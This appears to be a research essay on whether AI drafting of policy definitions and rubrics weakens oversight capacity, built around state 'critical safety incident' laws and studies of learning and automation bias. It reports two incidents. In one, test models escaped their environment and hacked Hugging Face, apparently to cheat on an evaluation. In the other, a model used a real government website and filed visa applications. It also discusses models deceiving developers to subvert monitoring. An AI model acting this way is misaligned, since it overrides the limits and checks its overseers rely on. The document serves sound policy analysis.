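# Does letting AI draft definitions, rubrics and policies weaken an institution's ability to oversee AI?

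## What is being delegated, and what would it mean for oversight capacity to erode?

Conceptual and policy drafting means writing the definitions, criteria and rules that an institution will later use to decide cases. A tax authority does this when it spells out what counts as income, and a university does it when it writes a rubric, a list of criteria (often with points) for scoring essays. Until recently people did all of this work, with help from precedents, consultants and lobbyists. Large language models, AI systems that generate text from instructions, can now produce a fluent first draft in minutes, and governments, regulators and AI companies increasingly ask for one. This can save considerable time. An essay in Social Europe cites a British government trial in which an AI assistant saved each of 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day.

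Some of these documents govern AI itself, such as a regulator's rules on which failures an AI developer must report, or a company's criteria for scoring a model's answers. Applying them well takes oversight capacity, which is an institution's ability to understand, question, correct and if necessary reject what an AI system does or produces. People who leave the drafting to AI may gradually lose the competence that oversight requires, including oversight of the AI that did the drafting. Whether this happens is largely an empirical question.

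### An example: the "critical safety incident"

Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, oblige developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Both apply to "frontier models", whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident. New York's duty starts on January 1, 2027 and allows 72 hours, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The definition itself is the same in both states. Four kinds of event qualify:

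- someone without authorisation accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that shape the model's outputs), and death or bodily injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

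"Catastrophic risk" means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition lists the kinds of incident that count, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

Legislators in California and New York had broader wording available to them. SB 53 was amended to narrow certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. An earlier New York bill, posted on the State Senate website, covered "safety incidents" that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which could have included near misses.

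The difference mattered in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The models were apparently looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California officials judged that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). But it was reportable under the European Union's AI Act (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*), and OpenAI disclosed it to the EU's AI Office.

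Nobody reported deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, so most of the American definition is easy to apply here. The clause on deception is harder. The models plainly got past their developer's controls, but it is unclear whether they used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" or simply found a flaw and exploited it. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's evaluation, which tested hacking skill, counts as one designed to elicit the deception of OpenAI. The statutes also give no number for how much extra risk counts as "materially increased".

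Officials will have to answer such questions. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of "critical safety incident". New York's legislators gave a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to adopt implementing rules. In both states a report must explain why the incident qualifies, so officials will weigh developers' arguments about the definition case by case. They will also receive proposals to change it. Constantin reported that in August OpenAI offered California wording that would cover conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. In November the state's own recommendations included expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's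 *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect early decisions, such as how to triage information about incidents, to shape California's handling of AI risk for years.

A small state office might have to publish guidance telling developers which events count as critical safety incidents, and its staff might have access to a capable language model.

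### Typing, proposing and defining

The office could delegate very different parts of this job. Suppose its staff have debated and decided that an escape from a test environment counts whenever the model hid its actions from the developer. If they then ask an AI system to turn their notes into four clean pages, they delegate only the write-up. They know what the pages should contain and can check them against the decision.

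Before deciding, they could also ask an AI for several possible readings of "deceptive techniques", with the arguments for each. The staff would still choose, but from a list they did not write, and they may never consider a reading that is missing from it. The Social Europe essay classes screening sources and triage as safe work for AI, but drafting the options in a ministerial brief as unsafe, because the wording there shapes what becomes politically thinkable and no later fact will correct it.

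Finally, the office could ask an AI to draft guidance explaining what a critical safety incident is. The draft will interpret "deceptive techniques", since guidance on the clause can hardly avoid doing so. It might limit the term to false statements by the model, which would leave out a model that quietly switches off a log. If staff polish the prose and publish it, the office will have adopted that definition without anyone there deciding on it.

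Delegating the definition of a term matters most because a definition decides a whole class of future cases before anyone has seen them. Its mistakes also tend to stay hidden. If the guidance wrongly excludes log-tampering, developers will not report it, and the office will see only a reassuringly short list of incidents. Defining a term also takes more deliberative competence than any other part of drafting. This is the ability to frame a question, weigh options, give reasons for a choice and apply them to new cases. An official who has worked out why a concealed escape should count as an incident can start from that reasoning when a developer reports something that nobody foresaw.

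In practice, these kinds of delegation overlap. Turning notes into prose can change a definition's meaning by accident. If "hid its actions" becomes "deliberately hid its actions", the office has committed itself to proving intent in a machine. An institution that thinks it has delegated only the typing may also have delegated decisions about meaning.

### The erosion claim as a chain

The claim that such delegation erodes oversight capacity consists of four linked claims:

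1. Drafting builds judgement.
2. Reviewing someone else's draft does not replace drafting.
3. Unused ability fades, first in people and then in the organisation.
4. The institution can then no longer judge AI outputs.

The argument depends on all four links holding. A reader who gave each link an 80 per cent chance of holding, assuming the links before it held, should give the whole chain only about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Each link can also hold to a degree, so oversight might weaken slightly rather than collapse.

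Drafting is supposed to build judgement by making the drafter work through awkward cases. An official defining "loss of control", for example, has to decide whether it counts if a model copied itself to another server because an engineer's faulty script instructed it to. A fair test would compare people who write a definition with people who spend the same time studying a good finished one, then ask both groups to classify and explain unfamiliar incidents. If the readers did as well as the writers, the argument that delegating drafting weakens oversight would fail at its first step.

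Even if drafting teaches officials, reviewing might teach them enough, since they will normally read an AI draft before publishing it, and careful reading is practice too. The erosion claim holds only if reviewers accept the draft's framing, overlook what it omits, or slip into automation complacency (checking a usually reliable automated system less closely than its errors warrant). It would fail here if reviewers of AI drafts found planted errors and omissions about as often as people who had first attempted their own version, and could defend the final text equally well.

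Fading can affect individual officials or whole offices, and one can happen without the other. An experienced official may keep good judgement for decades after last writing a definition, yet the office can still lose it when that official retires, because no junior colleague has had the practice. This is the main concern of the Social Europe essay, which expects institutions to cut junior posts first, since AI most easily matches their output, and points out that people learn judgement in those posts. It would count against fading if people who stopped drafting scored as well as ever on unaided tests years later, or if offices stayed competent through staff turnover, perhaps because newcomers got enough practice from ruling on disputed reports and hearing objections.

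The claim that lost skill leads to failed oversight needs its own evidence, because judging a text may call on different abilities from writing one, and an office can bring in outside auditors, technical tests or a second AI system. If offices whose staff had become poor drafters still rejected bad AI outputs as reliably as other offices did, their oversight would not have eroded.

Erosion is a change in people and organisations over time, and it could continue even if every AI-written draft were excellent. A poor definition is a separate problem because it can weaken oversight as soon as it takes effect, even if everyone is still competent.

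### Two look-alikes

Institutions that are already weak may delegate more. An office with three employees and a deadline may ask an AI system for a definition because nobody there can write one. A survey would then find that offices relying heavily on AI drafts are worse at judging AI, even though the weakness caused the delegation. A budget cut could produce the same pattern by causing both. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure competence before offices adopt AI, or compare similar offices that adopted it at different times for reasons unrelated to their quality. Randomly assigning the tool to teams would be better still. Causation may also run in both directions, with a weak office delegating and becoming weaker as a result, which is another reason to measure competence before adoption.

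A skill may also disappear without any loss that matters. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, separates several claims that people often conflate in debates about AI and learning. Some tasks become obsolete, as grinding grain and calculating with logarithm tables have for most people. Other skills remain necessary only in part. For example, a physician no longer does every calculation by hand but must still notice an implausible number. A much stronger claim is that the practice through which people acquired a capacity no longer matters, because they can get the output without it. Yao calls this "formative obsolescence" and argues that it does not follow from the obsolescence of a particular exercise.

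The imagined office could forget how to number subsections without harm, but forgetting how to tell whether a near miss belongs in the category would be a loss on any account of oversight. The importance of being able to write careful sentences unaided is harder to judge, because it depends on how much of that skill in judging cases people acquire by writing.

### Who makes the claim

The best-known version, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025), is broader than the chain. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they depended on human work and participation, and that as AI gradually replaces that participation, people lose the influence that came with being needed, even without a sudden takeover. This is mainly an argument about power and incentives. A ministry could keep all its skilled drafters and still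 become less responsive to citizens in this way, so evidence about whether drafting skill is lost settles only a small part of the case.

The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decision-making and isolate people from one another, and that the design of these systems is incompatible with civic institutions such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* that they attribute most of the damage to systems that work exactly as intended. But Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" in the sociological sense, which differs from "organisation", as they discuss in *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026). So the rule of law might weaken while one regulator's staff remained able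 to write and apply a definition, or the reverse.

Yao's argument is closer to the question of drafting. It assumes that AI can carry out any specified task flawlessly, and asks what people would still need to learn. They would need to be able to set ends, give reasons, contest decisions, refuse or revise a practice, and take part in it. Yao calls the erosion of these capacities "capacity dissolution", in which the output remains but people become less able to explain, contest or repair it. Each time delegation succeeds, people can lose another chance to learn how to govern it.

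Yao distinguishes capacity dissolution from ordinary deskilling, in which people become less able to do a task independently. Capacity dissolution can occur even while specialists keep their skills and a formal appeal route exists. In the imagined office, one lawyer might still be able to draft an excellent definition, while nobody who answers developers' questions can explain why it excludes cases that nearly meet it. Readers could not detect this problem from the published guidance. Yao observes that a policy memo used to be evidence that its author understood the alternatives, and that generative AI weakens this evidence. The article is a conceptual analysis and does not measure any loss of learning, so it makes the erosion claim more precise but does not show that erosion occurs.

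The Social Europe essay applies the worry directly to ministries and regulators. It comes closest to describing the full process, in which output holds steady while staff stop practising judgement, until too few people remain who could catch a confidently stated error. Its only figure, 26 minutes saved each day, measures the benefit of AI assistance, not the loss of judgement. The opposing view is that AI drafting can strengthen oversight, because it lets a short-staffed office compare more versions of a rule and find more of its gaps than its staff could alone.

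## Does drafting a definition or a policy build the ability to judge by it?

People who write a definition work through awkward cases and find out where their colleagues disagree, and they may later remember which wordings they rejected and why. Drafting could plausibly build judgement in these ways, but most of the relevant experiments measured simpler things, such as how much schoolchildren learned about science or how many words people remembered.

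### Three awkward incidents

Suppose an official in the small state office is drafting guidance on critical safety incidents, starting with a definition of "loss of control". The official's first attempt is "any action by a model that its developer did not authorise".

A real case suggests that the official's wording is too broad. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing in 2026 on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which went any further. This would not qualify as a loss of control under the California and New York statutes, because it caused no death or bodily injury, but the official's wording covers it, along with every other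 occasion when an AI system clicks the wrong button. The official could limit the term to models that resist correction. That would exclude the visa applications, but it would also exclude a model that did something dangerous before anyone tried to stop it.

The break-in at Hugging Face raises a different problem. Suppose the official has written that a model uses "deceptive techniques" when it gives its developer false information. OpenAI's models may not have given any. If the official widens the wording to cover any model that secretly gets around a control, the break-in probably fits, but the word "deceptive" then adds very little to the definition. A colleague trained in computer security might accept that wording, while a lawyer might insist on a false statement, and each may assume that the other agrees until they try to write the sentence together. They may also notice that an event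 can meet one part of the clause without the other, since a successful attack on a real company could demonstrate increased catastrophic risk even if the model deceived nobody.

Finally, the statutes exclude the theft of a frontier model's weights when nobody gets hurt. This exclusion results from the late narrowing of SB 53, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists that change among those that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. An official who knows this can see that the exclusion was a political compromise rather than an oversight. It would be wrong to reverse it quietly through guidance, or to infer from it that legislators thought such thefts unimportant.

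New York's 72-hour reporting period can start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If a criminal uses the stolen weights to injure someone a year after the theft, the theft may become reportable only then, and the developer may never hear of the injury.

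An official could also learn all this, and faster, from a good AI draft that discussed the same three incidents. The first link holds only if officials learn more by working through the cases themselves than by reading the draft.

### Writing, generating and explaining

The largest body of evidence on writing comes from schools. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) pooled 56 experiments in which pupils in grades 1 to 12 wrote about what they were studying. On average, the writers learned more than the comparison pupils, by 0.30 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average writer did better than about 62 per cent of the comparison group. The benefit was similar in all three subjects and at all ages, and it did not depend on study quality.

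Writing an argument might resemble drafting a policy more than writing a summary does. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023), a short review of the same meta-analysis, gives an average effect of 0.42 for argumentative texts. But this figure comes from only seven studies, and its confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.67, so writing arguments may be no better than other kinds of writing.

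These experiments support the idea that writing teaches, but they do not test whether writing a definition teaches more than carefully studying a good one. Graham and colleagues generally left out studies in which the comparison group also wrote to learn, so their result shows only that adding writing to lessons helps. Knowing more science is also different from being able to rule on a disputed case.

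Psychologists have compared producing with reading more directly, using much simpler material. In a classic experiment, some people read the word pair "winter – snow", while others see "winter – s_ _ _" and fill in the missing letters. People later remember the words they completed better than the words they read, which psychologists call the generation effect. *The generation effect* (Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues, 2007) pooled 86 studies and found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues), a later meta-analysis, covered 310 experiments. It found larger effects, according to *Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023), which summarises both analyses.

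In Bertsch and colleagues' analysis, the advantage was larger when researchers tested people more than a day later (0.64) than when they tested them immediately (0.41), which suggests that officials might retain what they worked out for themselves. But the advantage was only 0.09 when people had more than 50 items to learn, and a long policy may contain at least that many small decisions. These tests also measured only memory. They give some reason to think that a drafter will remember rejecting "any action the developer did not authorise", but they don't show that the drafter will apply the reason for rejecting it well.

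Explaining something can also show people how little they understand it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants' ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it much weaker for knowledge of facts, procedures and film plots.

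It is an open question whether a legal definition behaves more like a zip or a film plot, but its parts interact, as the deception clause does, so the illusion may well apply. An official who has read a fluent AI-written paragraph about loss of control might feel sure they understand it until a developer asks about the visa applications. However, Rozenblit and Keil mainly measured confidence, and more realistic confidence is only part of good judgement. Their method would also work on a text written by someone else, so a manager could ask staff to explain an AI's definition, case by case, without asking them to write one.

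### Students writing with ChatGPT

None of this research involved AI. The best-known experiment that did is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), which studied 54 students and other young adults from universities around Boston. Each person had 20 minutes to write a short essay on a question such as whether people should always think before they speak. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, a second used a search engine and a third had no tools. Everyone completed three sessions over several months. Eighteen returned for a fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided could use it. In every session, participants wore caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity.

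The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them a few minutes later. When they wrote without ChatGPT in the fourth session, their connectivity increased but stayed below that of people who had worked without tools from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues called this pattern an accumulation of "cognitive debt".

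Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticized the study in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculated that its design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, and they could not tell how the researchers had corrected for running up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data. They also found that the study contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. The search-engine group could quote from their essays about as well as people with no tools, which fits poorly with the idea that outside help in general creates a debt.

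The fourth session is especially hard to interpret because it had only 18 participants, who were rewriting essays on topics they had already covered. The neuroscientist Adam Green made both points to Scientific American in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*. Kosmyna told the magazine that more connectivity is not necessarily better, since it can also signal inefficient thinking or overload, and that the study cannot show whether habitual use changes how people think.

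For the question of drafting, the choice of measures is a bigger problem than the sample size, because remembering a sentence differs from being able to defend it. The researchers also asked participants about the arguments in their essays, which would have come closer to measuring deliberative competence, but Stanković and colleagues point out that the researchers reported no results from those questions. The researchers acknowledge on the project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, that they did not separate coming up with ideas from putting them into words. So the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of asking an AI to write up an official's decision from the effect of asking it to make the decision. The experiment fits with the generation effect, which is that people remember less of what they did not produce, but it is very weak evidence about judgement.

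### Criteria drift

A much smaller study comes closer to a regulator's work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners write criteria for judging AI outputs and then apply them. The practitioners, recruited through Twitter, included software engineers, machine-learning scientists and startup executives, and all had built products with language models.

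A language model read 100 tweets, picked out up to three well-known people or things from each and wrote a sentence about each one. It had instructions not to extract hashtags. The participants had up to 40 minutes to build a set of automatic checks that would separate the model's good outputs from its bad ones, and they thought aloud as they worked.

They used EvalGen, a tool the researchers had built. A language model suggested criteria in plain English, and participants could edit or delete these and add their own. While the tool turned the criteria into working checks, participants graded outputs as good or bad. The tool then picked the checks that best matched their grades and showed them how close the match was. Six people asked for suggested criteria straight away, and one wrote a criterion before asking for suggestions. The other two graded five to ten outputs before looking at any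 criteria.

Grading changed what participants looked for. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough if most were. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and had to rethink what the rule against hashtags was for. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Some went back and changed their earlier grades.

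Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. They concluded that people cannot fully determine their criteria before judging outputs, for two reasons. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading. Some criteria also depend on what a particular model does. Few people would write a rule about stripped hashtags before seeing a model strip one, and a new model may fail in ways nobody has seen.

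The researchers doubt that a few more hours would have settled the participants' criteria, because people were adapting their standards to the outputs in front of them, and new outputs would keep arriving. They compare this to courts, which never completely settle their standards because new cases keep coming, and to teachers, who revise their rubrics as they mark.

Observing nine people for 40 minutes cannot establish that something is impossible. The argument from new outputs is more convincing, and it applies well to AI regulation. For example, OpenAI proposed rewording California's definition after the Hugging Face break-in.

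Drift is not always an improvement, though. The two participants who relaxed the rule on proper nouns may have understood their goal better, or they may have lowered their standards to fit what the model produced. A regulator that repeatedly sees the same failure could likewise come to treat it as normal. One participant twice graded an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether participants judged new outputs better afterwards. It shows that judging cases changes people's criteria, which is necessary for learning from cases but does not prove that they learned.

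### Could editing, arguing or grading teach as much?

The same study provides some of the best evidence against the first link. Seven of the nine participants started with criteria that were mostly AI-written, and eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions reflected what they wanted. One said the suggestions helped with writer's block. People who had started this way still changed their criteria while grading, because they saw actual outputs. An institution can keep having people grade outputs even if an AI writes its first drafts.

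The order of grading and writing criteria may still matter. The two participants who graded first found doing so very useful, and one said they could not have extracted all the rules from the prompt alone. Others regretted starting with the criteria, and one suggested making everyone look at 20 examples before writing any criteria. This suggests that an office might learn more by having staff judge a set of incidents before they see an AI's draft, but with so few participants the evidence is weak.

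A meta-analysis by Schindler and Richter provides some evidence on editing. It covers experiments in which one group read a text while another reconstructed the same text by filling in missing letters or putting scrambled sentences in order. The second group learned more, by 0.41 standard deviations, and the extra time they spent did not explain the difference. They had invented none of the content, so people can benefit from working on a text that someone else wrote.

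Reconstruction helped most when it required thinking that the text did not already encourage. Earlier researchers had proposed, for example, that sorting scrambled sentences suits explanatory texts because it makes readers work out how the ideas relate, although experiments on this have given inconsistent results. An AI draft arrives complete and in order, so an official who only corrects its wording is in much the same position as the group who read the intact text. The official would be doing something closer to reconstruction by taking the definition apart, looking for visa applications where it fails, and rebuilding it.

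It is harder to assess whether arguing over a draft builds the ability to judge by it. The school experiments tested written arguments rather than discussion, and nobody in Shankar and colleagues' study debated criteria with a colleague. Discussion could plausibly teach as much as drafting, because an opponent raises awkward cases that a lone writer would miss. That depends on whether participants can see what is wrong with a text they did not write, or what is missing from it.

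This evidence fits a broader version of the first link better than the original. People seem to learn from making a rule work on particular cases, and drafting is one way to get them to do that. An office could let AI write the first draft and keep most of the benefit, but only if staff still work through cases and make the rule fit them.

Staff may not revise the criteria themselves, because AI developers are automating revision as well as drafting. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes a system that builds directly on criteria drift, the tendency of people to change their criteria as they grade outputs. It derives criteria from the points where several attempts at a task differ, rather than from a user's grades. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that adds criteria while a model is training, as new errors appear. The added criteria put more emphasis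 than the original human-written rubrics on evidence and on making the rubric harder to game. Both projects support the idea that criteria should change in response to outputs, but neither replicates the study of criteria drift in people. A rubric could improve in this way without the staff who rely on it learning anything.

### From students to committees

Very little of this evidence comes from people who make policy. The benefit of writing was about the same in primary school and high school, so it shows no sign of fading with age. But an experienced lawyer may already know how to test a definition and gain less from writing another. Research on professionals is only beginning, and according to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

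Policies are also usually the work of groups, and a group can fail to learn even when its members do. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) distinguishes two uses of the term "cognitive debt". Kosmyna and colleagues apply it to individuals, while the software researcher Storey uses it for a team's loss of shared understanding of a system. A committee in which one member writes and the rest approve may have little shared understanding to lose, and if an AI takes over the writing, only that member loses practice. A committee that argues over every clause could lose much more.

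Members of a group also have to discover where they disagree. All of Shankar and colleagues' participants had a criterion against hashtags, but one did not want "Nike" extracted from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same check for the symbol, which suited only one of them. This caused no conflict because they were working separately. But two committee members could approve the same AI-written sentence and not learn that they meant different things by it until a developer's report arrived.

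Such reports may be rare because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, so a state office could go for years with hardly any real cases to judge. According to the text in AGORA, California also exempts the reports from its public records law and publishes only anonymised, aggregated information about them each year. The few officials who read the full reports may get some practice in applying the definition, but most legislators and outside experts will not. The officials' successors will not either, unless the office keeps old cases for them to work through.

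## Do reviewers find what is wrong in an AI-written draft?

The second link in the erosion claim, that reviewing a draft does not replace writing one, depends partly on how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch nearly all the errors they would have avoided in their own version, the office loses little by letting the AI write the first draft.

Suppose the small state office is in New York, and its AI-written guidance on critical safety incidents contains three wrong choices. It gives developers California's 15 days to report an incident instead of New York's 72 hours. It limits "deceptive techniques" to false statements. It also has no rule for cases where someone uses stolen weights to injure people a year after the theft. A reviewer can check the deadline against the statute in a minute. The narrow reading of deception is harder to catch because it is a defensible interpretation, though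 a bad one. The missing rule is also hard to catch because nothing in the draft points to it.

### Complacency and bias

Psychologists first measured the harm from trusting automation too much in a flight simulator. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. For some people the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, and for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant share were much worse than the others at noticing the system's failures. When participants had no other task, they noticed failures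 very efficiently whether or not the share varied.

This is automation complacency, and it looks like a problem of divided attention. Someone with three jobs attends least to the one that seems to need it least. In an office with a handful of staff, nobody's only job is to review drafts, and when an AI system's drafts are all about equally good, the reviewer never has a reason to look harder. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a malfunction on an instrument panel is unambiguous once someone looks at it, whereas a reviewer could study the narrow definition of deception for an hour and still think it reasonable.

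Automation bias means following an automated recommendation when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. It can lead to errors of commission, as when an official sees "72 hours" in the statute but leaves "15 days" in the draft, assuming the AI knows of an exception. It can also lead to errors of omission, as when an official never thinks about stolen weights because the draft didn't mention them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two reasons why people follow bad automated advice: they overlook signs of an error, or they think the system is a better judge than they are. People who prefer mental shortcuts are especially prone to automation bias.

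Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central role in both. Both affect experts as well as novices, and automation bias also affects teams. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. If that is right, instructing staff to read AI drafts carefully will not achieve much.

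### How readily do officials and experts defer?

Later experiments are more encouraging about public officials. In one series, participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. Participants showed no sign of deferring more to the algorithm than to the expert. They were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, but the source of the prediction made no significant difference to this. The researchers also found little general automation bias when they used the design with Dutch civil servants.

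These results suggest that an algorithm sways officials no more than a human adviser does, so a consultant's draft might mislead the New York office just as easily as an AI's. They do not show that officials scrutinise advice well. The effect of stereotypes is also a concern, because an official who already thinks of deception as lying may too readily approve a draft that defines it that way.

In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed officials who deal directly with the public and use algorithmic tools in their decisions. Most combined the tool's output with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few simply deferred to it. But interviewees can only report deference they notice in themselves.

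Experiments that count errors find modest rates among people with relevant training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public, and found that 3.9 per cent of the cadets' responses followed incorrect AI advice, against 9.0 per cent of the public's. The researchers measured only errors of commission. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Across 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of a clinically relevant threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

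Those 38 cases are about 7 per cent of all the assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the experts' error rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher. The experts also had an advantage that reviewers of a draft often lack, because they recorded their own estimates before seeing the AI's. An official who opens a finished draft may have no view of their own about what "deceptive techniques" should mean to compare with the draft's definition.

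### Checking what a language model wrote

The experiment closest to reviewing a draft comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to the PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the erroneous drafts unchanged, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately, but three-quarters of the participants considered the drafts safe.

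If the range of 13 to 15 refers to the individual errors, 65 to 75 per cent of physicians missed each one. That is well above the share who sent the draft untouched, so some must have edited the reply and left the error in. The same could easily happen in the New York office, where a lawyer might improve every sentence of the definition without asking whether deception requires a false statement. However, the experiment was a simulation with only twenty physicians. All of them worked from drafts, so it cannot show how many errors they would have made writing alone.

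A much larger experiment helps to explain why people let errors stand. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves to control which ones were wrong. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions than those who did not. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect.

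Objecting to a draft definition takes more work than signing off on it. An official who thinks the draft defines deception too narrowly has to propose a better definition, and perhaps defend it to colleagues who were ready to publish.

Checking an AI draft can also use up the time the draft saved. Dartmouth College's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI-generated replies than writing their own. The researchers developed a tool that compares AI-generated replies with real ones, and analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. If checking takes that long, an office that adopted AI drafting to save time would have to give up the saving or review less thoroughly.

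Reviewers may defer less to a model if they see arguments for more than one answer. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants estimated which of two answers to a question was correct, before and after interacting with a language model that had made its own guess. On average they moved 1.60 towards the model's guess on a log-odds scale, which would take an undecided person from 50 to about 83 per cent confidence in that guess. Participants who also saw AI-written arguments for both answers moved only 1.07, which would take the same person to about 74 per cent. But the researchers found no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone, so deferring less did not appear to make them useful overseers.

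Human review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes up medical appointments, reports that when clinicians checked notes produced by speech recognition, clinically significant errors fell from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. These clinicians had probably been in the room, so they could compare the note with what they remembered. The office's staff would be in a similar position if they had already decided what counts as deception and asked the AI only to write up their decision. The review also notes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

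Reviewers may become worse at spotting errors as they grow familiar with an AI. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) describes experiments in which people came to rely more on AI over time if it gave them direct answers than if it supported their own deliberation. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The essay gives no sample sizes or error rates, so the size of the effect is unclear. It also concerns vigilance towards a familiar tool, which could decline even in people who had kept their skills.

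### How a draft steers its reviewer without containing an error

People's judgements tend to stay close to the first suggestion they encounter, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. If a draft defines deceptive techniques as "false statements", a reviewer may consider small changes, such as "false or misleading statements" or "knowingly false statements". Someone writing the definition from scratch might have asked whether deception requires a statement at all.

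Green describes a similar effect in experiments on bail and sentencing. Judges, law students and laypeople who saw an algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk gave risk more weight relative to other considerations in their simulated decisions. Even a perfectly accurate estimate could have this effect, because it makes risk more prominent.

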